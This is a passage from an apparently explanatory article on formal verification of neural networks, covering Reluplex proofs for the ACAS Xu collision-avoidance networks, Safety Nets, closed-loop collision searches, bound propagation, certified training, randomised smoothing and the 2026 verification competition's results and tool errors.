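Suppose we ask whether the same network can output 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each ReLU can reach 1, so a crude bound on their sum is 2, which doesn't rule out 1.5. Repairs will never succeed, so Reluplex has to split on the first ReLU. If the first ReLU is active, x is at least 0, the second ReLU gives 0, and the output is x, which is at most 1. If the first ReLU is inactive, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows 1.5, so the network can never output it. One split was enough because fixing the state of the first ReLU also determined the output of the second.

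The same thing happens on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks. After Katz and colleagues had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits on the other values often left only one possible case for each remaining ReLU.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Shortcuts like these can't work on every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Part of the proof is easy: anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once. The rest shows that a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check this condition:

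1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute this result for each of n conditions and add the results. The total is n only if every condition holds. Some extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach n would solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

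A verifier's speed on one network does not reliably predict its speed on the next. Katz and colleagues tested Gurobi, a commercial solver, on eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks. It solved three in about a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

The ten properties took much longer than those simple queries. "Clear" in the table below stands for "clear of conflict".

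| | Situation and requirement | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
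| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
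| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

Katz and colleagues drew opposite conclusions from the two false properties. For property 2, they decided the networks were acceptable, because they tend to repeat the previous advisory and so may prefer a turn even when the intruder is far away. But for property 8, they concluded that the network was wrong, because its answer differed from the table's, and they planned to retrain it.

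The short descriptions of the properties are also broader than the proofs. Property 6 is described as the network advising "clear" when the intruder is far away, but its region includes only intruders whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite the aircraft's own. The proof does not cover an equally distant intruder crossing at a right angle. Properties 5 to 10 each cover only one of the 45 networks. Someone who has to approve the system therefore needs to read the inequalities and the list of networks to know what was proved.

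Reluplex's arithmetic is another weak point because it rounds numbers as it calculates. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they say this does not guarantee soundness. Rounding can produce false certificates, as it did for Murray's tampered digit network.

### Regions compared with small balls

Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to check local robustness. For five arbitrary inputs to one network, they tested whether the advisory could change within a given L-infinity distance. They proved that it could not change within 0.1 for three of the inputs, and found a change within 0.05 for the other two. Smaller distances were much faster to check. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

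As with image classifiers, a ball proof shows that the answer is stable near one input, but not that it is correct. A proof of Property 5 shows that the network gives the correct advisory throughout a region that an engineer chose for its physical meaning. It also implies local robustness at every state inside the region, out to the region's edge. Proofs of Properties 3 and 4 don't imply this, because those properties only rule out "clear". The network could still switch from a left turn to a right turn between two nearly identical states.

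A collision-avoidance network should not be locally robust everywhere. As an intruder gets closer, the advisory has to change from "clear" to a turn at some distance, and two nearly identical states just on either side of that distance should get different advisories. An engineer needs to know whether the change happens at the right distance.

Reluplex can in principle compare a network's outputs on every pair of nearby inputs at once. The verifier encodes two copies of the network, requires their inputs to be within some distance of each other, and checks whether any score can differ between the copies by more than a set amount. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks. Later work has extended Reluplex to other designs, such as convolutional networks (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026).

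### Safety Nets: keeping the table where the network fails

Ten properties cover only a small part of what the table specifies, and the networks often differ from the table where it matters most. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the ACAS Xu tables. The networks matched the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the tables' advisory is "clear", but on only 57% to 70% of states where it is a turn. Some of this gap may exist because the networks learned from an early version of the table. An average over all states would hide the gap, because "clear" is the correct advisory for a large part of the grid.

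A Safety Net keeps the network and adds a small extract of the table to cover its mistakes. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues introduced the design for horizontal turns in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They first divided the inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. For each box, a verifier checks whether the network can give an advisory that the table gives at none of the corners. If the table gives "strong right" at every corner, the network must give "strong right" throughout the box. If the table gives "weak right" at some corners and "strong right" at others, the network may give either.

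When the verifier doesn't prove that a box is safe, the developers store the table's entries for that box. In flight, the program first checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the program uses the table's advisory, and otherwise it runs the network. A weak verifier therefore increases the memory needed but doesn't make the system less safe, because the program uses the table for every box the verifier can't decide.

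The team first ran a fast verifier based on bound propagation, which calculates limits on each layer's values from the limits on the previous layer. They used Reluplex and a similar tool only on the remaining boxes. To keep the work manageable, they assumed both aircraft were at the same altitude and flew at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. The two network designs they selected matched the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time.

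Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had released as open-source stand-ins for the real systems. HCAS advises turns and assumes that both aircraft fly at one fixed speed. VCAS advises climbs and descents. Without using a verifier, they ran each network on every grid point and stored the points it got wrong. They also trained the networks on the same grid points, which would usually be a mistake in machine learning, but here the aim is to memorise a table.

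| | HCAS | VCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share of grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues describe these totals as reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. However, their baseline is the 4 GiB needed for the real ACAS Xu table, and the HCAS and VCAS tables are far smaller. Julian and Kochenderfer give the size of the VCAS score table as 1.22 GB, so the VCAS Safety Net is only five or six times smaller than that table.

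Even that comparison is too favorable to the Safety Nets, because the score table holds a number for every advisory, while these Safety Nets return only the chosen one. Storing the chosen advisory without a network, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, and they present their results as a demonstration of the method. In the full ACAS Xu system, each network would have to cover over a billion states, so compression would matter much more.

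A network may not be the best way to compress the ACAS Xu tables. Boniol and colleagues turned each one into a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the input that merges branches leading to the same answers. Each table covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB. Each diagram takes up less than 3 MB and gives the same advisory as its table at every grid point. Like the new Safety Nets, the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu uses to choose an advisory when there is more than one intruder.

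### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues guarantee 100% correct outputs "across the entire discretized input space", which means only at the grid points they checked. An aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, so their system rounds the current state to the nearest one and gives the advisory for that point. This makes its behaviour on nearby inputs easy to predict, since all states that round to the same point get the same advisory, but the guarantee doesn't show that the advisory is right for all of them.

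How much that matters depends on how the original system reads its table between grid points. Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest grid point. If so, a Safety Net that rounds the same way also matches the original system between grid points. Christensen and colleagues say that the original implementations interpolate, blending the scores of the surrounding points. The Safety Net's advisories can then differ from the original system's between grid points, and the 100% figure doesn't count those differences. The boxes of Damour and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, because a verifier checked the network's answers throughout each box and not just at its corners.

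Both versions assume that the table is right. Boniol and colleagues used their diagrams to check the ten Reluplex properties directly on the tables, extending most of them to all five tables, one for each previous advisory. Property 8, which the network had violated, holds in the table, so that error did come from the network. But property 5 fails in the tables for "weak right" and "strong right", and property 7 fails in those for "weak left" and "weak right". (They also report failures for properties 1 and 2, but the original versions of those concern scores, which the diagrams do not store.)

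These failures are consistent with the earlier proofs, because Katz and colleagues tested properties 5 and 7 only on networks for the case where the previous advisory was "clear", and both properties hold in the table for that case. But the failures show that the table and the engineers' expectations can conflict. The table may contain errors, or the properties may be too simple, since there may be good reasons for an aircraft that is already turning to keep turning. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the properties should count as the true specification, and until someone decides, "correct" can only mean "the same as the table".

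### Following the aircraft over time

Even a perfect set of single-step properties wouldn't show that the aircraft avoids collisions. An advisory changes where the aircraft will be a second later, which changes the next advisory, and a series of individually reasonable turns can end in a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer call the Reluplex properties "sanity checks" for this reason. Closed-loop verification analyzes the network and the aircraft's motion together. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the task as proving that no unsafe state is reachable from any allowed starting state within a given time.

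Julian and Kochenderfer used a verifier to bound a network's possible scores, then used limits on how the aircraft can move to work out every situation that could follow. If no sequence of steps leads to a near mid-air collision, the system is safe under those limits. The method deliberately overestimates what can happen, so a proof of safety is reliable, but a failed proof may be a false alarm. They proved safety for both HCAS and VCAS networks, but could no longer do so once they allowed the aircraft to manoeuvre freely enough.

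Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted the same for the 45 original networks, with speeds free to vary. Their assumptions all favored the system: perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They defined a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation.

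Bak and Tran used an idea from Jia and Rinard's *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021). If a program rounds the inputs to a grid before they reach the network, proving a property only requires running the network on each grid point. Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings, then worked backwards from collisions. For each group of collision states, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that leads to those states. They repeated this until they ran out of possible earlier states or reached a starting point outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet. Such a starting point meant that aircraft using the rounded system could collide. They then replayed the encounter on the original networks, without rounding, to check whether the aircraft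 still collided.

Finding a real collision usually took less than a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft from behind. The slow aircraft has already left the intruder's path, but the network keeps turning it right until it crosses back. About a minute after the start, the two are 254 feet apart. Without the system, they would have missed each other. Bak and Tran analysed the networks and not the table, so the table might have caused the same collision.

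Another collision was probably caused by the way the network receives its inputs. The network takes the intruder's direction as a number between −180 and 180 degrees. An intruder directly behind the aircraft can be at either end of this scale, so a tiny movement can change the input from −180 to 180. In the encounter that Bak and Tran describe, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" at such a jump, a few seconds before the collision. The two situations were almost identical physically, but their inputs were as far apart as the scale allows. A ball around one would not have included the other, so a proof of local robustness would not have revealed the problem. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump caused many of the HCAS networks' errors, and suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which don't jump.

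Random simulation finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number engineers had used to evaluate the original system. Each batch contained about 17 near collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and an average of 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. Across 150 million same-altitude simulations, the fastest aircraft to have a near collision while following the system's advice was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882 feet per second.

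Simulation can estimate how often collisions happen, which the search can't. Engineers traditionally judge such systems by whether they reduce the overall number of near collisions. A system can pass that test and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the encounter where the aircraft turned back into the intruder's path. An authority has to decide whether to accept a system that does this.

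Bak and Tran got a proof of safety once they required the aircraft itself to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to the system with rounding, so it would cover a real aircraft only if the rounding were part of the flight software. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at those speeds can close at more than 2,000 feet per second, fast enough to cross the whole 1,000-foot width of the danger zone between two checks. The proof therefore does not rule out a collision between checks, though Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

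## Image classifiers with a guaranteed radius

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 and an ImageNet classifier often has 150,528. Reluplex is far too slow for networks that large. Engineers mostly use one of two other methods to guarantee that an image classifier's answer stays the same within a radius. Bound propagation calculates limits on the values in every layer, then checks whether those limits allow another label to win. Randomised smoothing replaces the network's single answer with a majority vote of its answers on noisy copies of the image, then calculates a radius from the size of the majority.

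### Limits for every layer

Interval arithmetic is the simplest kind of bound propagation. It takes the lowest and highest value of each input, calculates the lowest and highest value each unit in the first layer could have, and repeats this for each later layer.

Suppose a network has one input x, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Two units both compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. Interval arithmetic tracks only that each unit lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so it bounds the output between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. This range is correct, since it contains 0, but it is too wide because the two units are always equal. In an image classifier, thousands of units depend on the same pixels, and the ranges widen with every layer.

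To get tighter limits, the program has to keep track of what the values have in common. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives an example with two numbers that each lie between 0 and 2:

x₁ = 1 − ½a − ½c,  x₂ = 1 + ½a + ½b

Here a, b and c can each be anything from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic puts the sum x₁ + x₂ between 0 and 4. But x₁ and x₂ share the term a, which cancels when we add them, so the sum is 2 + ½b − ½c, which lies between 1 and 3. Researchers call a set described this way a zonotope.

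CROWN, the method behind the most successful verifiers, instead bounds each unit's value between two linear functions of the input. In the first example x is always positive, so ReLU(x) is exactly x, and the output is x − x = 0, which removes the false range.

The method is less exact when x can have either sign. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1. ReLU(x) now bends at zero, and no straight line can follow it. From above, CROWN uses the line (x + 1)/2, which touches the ReLU at both ends of the range. From below, it can use any line s·x with a slope s between 0 and 1. The output of the small network is then at most

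(x + 1)/2 − s·x.

With s = 0 or s = 1, this can be as high as 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With s = ½, x cancels and the limit is ½. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of −½, so a good choice of slope halves the range. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights.

To check a classifier, the program starts from the margin between the chosen label and another label. It works back through the layers, replacing each ReLU with its linear limits, until it has a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. If that function is c at the original image and has weights wᵢ, and each pixel value can change by at most ε, the margin is at least

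c − ε × (sum of the sizes of the wᵢ).

If this is above zero for every other label, the answer cannot change. The subtracted term is the same sum an attacker exploits in a linear classifier, but here it is an upper limit on the damage any attack could do.

### Splitting the cases that remain

In the example with x between −1 and 1, CROWN's best range is still [−½, ½]. Branch and bound tightens this to exactly 0 by considering positive and negative x separately. Both units equal x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, so the output is 0 in either case.

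In a larger network, the program picks a ReLU whose state it doesn't know, splits the problem into an active and an inactive case, and recalculates the limits for each. It drops a case once the limits prove that the margin stays above zero, and splits the others again. Reluplex also splits ReLUs, but it relies on a linear solver. Bound propagation consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many cases at once. The number of cases can still double with every split, so some proofs take too long to finish.

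*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The competition included the ten ACAS Xu properties, some of which Reluplex had taken days to settle or failed to settle. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network within the limit of 116 seconds per combination, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

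### Training a network so that the proof works

On an ordinary image network, the limits are usually too loose to prove much. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theorems showing that some network can approximate the desired function and still be simple enough for interval arithmetic to verify. But the known way of constructing such a network probably makes it exponentially large.

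Certified training uses interval arithmetic to calculate an upper limit on the network's worst error in the ball, and adjusts the weights to lower that limit. This makes the network more robust and its robustness easier to prove. Adversarial training instead minimises the error found by an attack, which may miss the worst error. A method called MTL-IBP combines the two by minimising a weighted average of the error under attack and the upper limit from intervals.

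For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The radii are L-infinity distances. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished checks |
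| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 did not finish, and these used almost five weeks of computing time. Because of them, we can tell from these results which network is easier to verify, but not which is more robust. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but if every unfinished check had ended in a proof, the wide network would have reached 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

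At the larger radius, 8/255, certified networks are much less accurate than the best networks without a proof. The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench classifies 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and 75.28% under attack. The best certified network in the table classifies only 57.19% correctly without an attack, and its certified accuracy is 35.49%. Choosing the certified network means accepting far more mistakes on ordinary images in exchange for a guarantee on about a third of them.

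### How large a network a verifier can handle

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that Ladner and colleagues set for it, some of which allowed a single pixel to change and others every pixel. A verifier can therefore work on a network of that size, but 18 proofs on selected images are weak evidence of how often it would succeed on the whole ImageNet test set.

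Transformers are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear function than a ReLU network. The competition's two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 had 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, while the smallest version of DINOv2 has 21 million. The two competition models classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. For a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each.

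Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 and received full marks, but there is reason to doubt this result. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a program that always printed "proved" would probably have scored just as well. On a set of CIFAR-100 networks built from more familiar parts, ACT produced 35 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 127, though it may simply handle transformers well.

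Factors other than size can also make networks hard to verify. Three traffic-sign classifiers in the competition had fewer than two million parameters each, but most of their weights could only be +1 or −1. Nobody proved any of the 45 properties set for them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing works without examining the network's internals. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start with any classifier, called the base classifier. They add Gaussian noise to an image, shifting each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and record the base classifier's answer. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give under this noise.

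Let pA be the probability of the most likely label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume the worst case for the runner-up, pB = 1 − pA, and the formula becomes

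R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

If σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "red light", the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attacker could change 1,000 colour values by five brightness steps each without exceeding that radius.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. We know only that the base classifier gives label A on a share pA of the cloud. When an attacker moves the image, the cloud moves with it, and some copies may cross into regions where the base classifier gives another label. Cohen and colleagues proved that label A loses the most votes when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's movement. Along that direction, the copies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so a share pA lies on label A's side when the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) from the centre. Label A keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud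 reaches the boundary, so that distance is the radius.

The proof uses only the base classifier's votes, so the method works for a network of any size or design. Nobody can prove a larger radius from those votes alone.

### Why noise works here when it fails as a test

Random noise can be used to rule out adversarial examples, even though it is a poor way to find them. For the earlier linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and a score of 5, an attacker can flip the answer with a change of L2 size just over 0.5, but random noise of 0.05 per input almost never flips it.

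With σ = 0.5, the noise typically moves the score by about 5, and the label changes in 16% of the copies. Then pA is 0.84, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1, and the radius is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, exactly the distance an attacker needs. The noise has to be strong enough to cause mistakes, because the distance to the boundary is calculated from the share of mistakes.

The smoothed and base classifiers always agree when the base classifier is linear, but they may disagree when it is a deep network, and **the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier**. A tiny change within the radius may flip the base network's answer even if the vote is certain to stay the same. A manufacturer who certified the vote but installed the base network in a car would therefore have no guarantee. To keep the guarantee, the car would have to add noise to every camera frame, run the network many times and count the votes.

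### Sampling error and running time

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely label and 100,000 more to measure how often the network returns that label. They then replace the measured frequency with a lower confidence limit, chosen so that the probability of an invalid radius is at most 0.1%. If the network labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "red light", the limit is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63.

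The 0.1% applies to each image separately. A test set of 10,000 images could produce up to ten invalid certificates on average, and a camera taking 30 frames per second could produce up to about a hundred in an hour. Developers can lower these limits while reducing the radius only slightly.

Sampling also limits how large a radius anyone can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the confidence limit for pA is 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. Doubling that radius at the same σ would take hundreds of trillions of copies. More noise also raises the largest certifiable radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues built were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25 and 44% accurate at σ = 1.

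Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image. With so few votes, however, the program can't always determine which label would win, and it declined to answer on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can make this happen more often by moving an image almost to the edge of its radius, where the vote is nearly tied. The certificate remains valid even when the classifier gives the car no answer.

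### From noisy training to denoising

The base classifier must recognise images under heavy noise, which ordinary networks can't do. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. Later researchers instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. Since 2022, many have used diffusion models as the denoiser, because these networks, which are also behind many image generators, learn to remove noise from pictures.

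Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, looked at what the denoiser gets wrong. It estimates the noise and subtracts it, so the cleaned image is

original image + σ × (actual noise − estimated noise),

with both noises measured in units of σ. The error grows with σ, and the classifier receives images unlike any it saw in training. The team searched for noise that led to the most damaging errors and trained the classifier on the results. They report the highest certified accuracies to that date on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

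Smoothing still lowers ordinary accuracy when denoising is used. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) started with a classifier that was right on 88.6% of ImageNet images. One version of the smoothed classifier was right on 70%, 60% and 48% at the three noise levels tested.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3 in the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes to the input. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. The new method is also nearly ten times faster, because it calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network instead of running the network on thousands of noisy copies of the input. But a deep network is close to linear only over short distances, so without a bound on the approximation error, these radii are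 estimates and not certificates in the sense of Cohen and colleagues.

### Certificates without sampling

The margin check also gives an L2 radius without random sampling, but it needs a tight bound on the Lipschitz constant. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, get one by building a network from layers that hardly distort distances. Most of the network's weights form orthogonal matrices, which rotate a list of numbers without stretching it. The network also shifts parts of the image sideways instead of using ordinary convolutions, because the paper proves that a shift (with or without a change of sign) is the only convolution of this type that preserves all distances. Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does the whole network.

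Earlier networks of this kind stopped improving as they grew, but Hu and colleagues' network kept improving up to two billion parameters. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, its ordinary accuracy is 41.0% and its certified accuracy is 22.4%, up from 14.2% for the earlier network they compare it with. At the much smaller radius of 36/255, its ordinary accuracy is 57.0% and its certified accuracy is 41.2%.

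At a radius of 1, smoothing was already ahead in 2019, with an ordinary accuracy of 57% and a certified accuracy of 37%. LipNeXt's advantage is that its certificates have no sampling error and take a fraction of a second to compute. That matters more when every camera frame needs a certificate than when a test set can be certified overnight.

### When the verifier is wrong

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted the incorrect results of each tool in the main part of the 2026 competition:

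| Tool | Incorrect results |
| --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had none. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

The count of incorrect results includes both false proofs and cases where a tool reported a counterexample but didn't supply a valid one. Many of Agate's errors came from a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Invalid counterexamples waste an engineer's time, but they don't make an unsafe network look safe. But the count misses every false proof for which no other tool found a counterexample. One set of problems, SoundnessBench, addresses this by hiding counterexamples where common attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, and its one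 incorrect result was also on this set.

Rounding makes it harder to say what counts as an error. To allow for it, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could be right. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the rules exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with fixed software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool received full marks, but the organisers did not count the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

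Murray had to tamper with a network to make rounding errors produce false certificates, but this also happens on benchmarks designed to expose it. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite one from 2025 on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

A verifier can allow for rounding by always rounding its lower limits down and its upper limits up. PyRAT, which came third in both 2025 and 2026, is designed to give sound results despite rounding. In 2025, its developers entered it on a machine without a GPU (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 they switched to one with a GPU, although they describe its handling of rounding as sound only on a CPU. The guarantee also depends on the deployed system, which may add the same numbers in a different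 order and get a different rounded result.

The competition's organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. An authority would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than a verifier.

### Equal accuracy, unequal certificates

Le and Cao also asked whether networks trained in the same way are equally easy to certify. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. Training stopped once a network reached 99.4% accuracy, so the ten accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

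At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, the networks' certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of about 83 points between the best and worst. A developer could not have predicted this variation from the networks' test accuracy.

The size of the spread depends partly on the choice of radius. Average certified accuracy drops from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A spread of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to networks whose typical certified radius differs by roughly 0.001, or about 15%. That difference is much less dramatic, but it still matters when a network has to meet a fixed radius. Some of the spread may also reflect how long the proofs take, because a check that ran out of time counted as a failure.

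On a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. Le and Cao compare these spreads with the improvements in certified accuracy reported in 11 papers, including *LipNeXt* with its gain of 8 points on ImageNet. The improvements were at most 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The comparison is a good reason to ask for repeated training runs, but it doesn't show that the improvements were luck, because the 11 papers used other training methods and mostly other data, and their results may vary less between seeds.

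Le and Cao caution that if a developer trains many networks and keeps the one with the most certificates, its advantage may not carry over to new images. They split their 100 images into two halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.311 on the Mars images. The lower figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten networks and 50 images in each half.

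Choosing the best network does not invalidate its certificates, because each certificate is a proof about that network's weights. For the same reason, the certificates don't apply to any other network, including one the developer later retrains with the same code and data. An authority that approved a system partly on its certified accuracy would need a new verification after every retraining.

### What a camera changes

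All of these certificates cover a ball of pixel values, but the changes a camera makes to an image rarely fit inside one. If every value in a 224-by-224 colour image rises by one brightness step (1/255), the L2 size of the change is about 1.5, which is too large for a certificate at a radius of 1. An L-infinity certificate at 1/255 covers that change, but not a one-pixel shift.

One problem set in the 2026 competition, MetaRoom, tests classifiers against small camera movements. Its designers simulated a camera moving slightly forwards or turning in an indoor scene, and recorded the lowest and highest value that each pixel took. The verifier had to prove that the label stays the same for every image within those limits. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples for 6. But the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of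 a degree. The limits also let every pixel vary independently, so they include a vast number of images that no camera position could produce. For a larger movement, the verifier would have to prove the label for even more of these impossible images.

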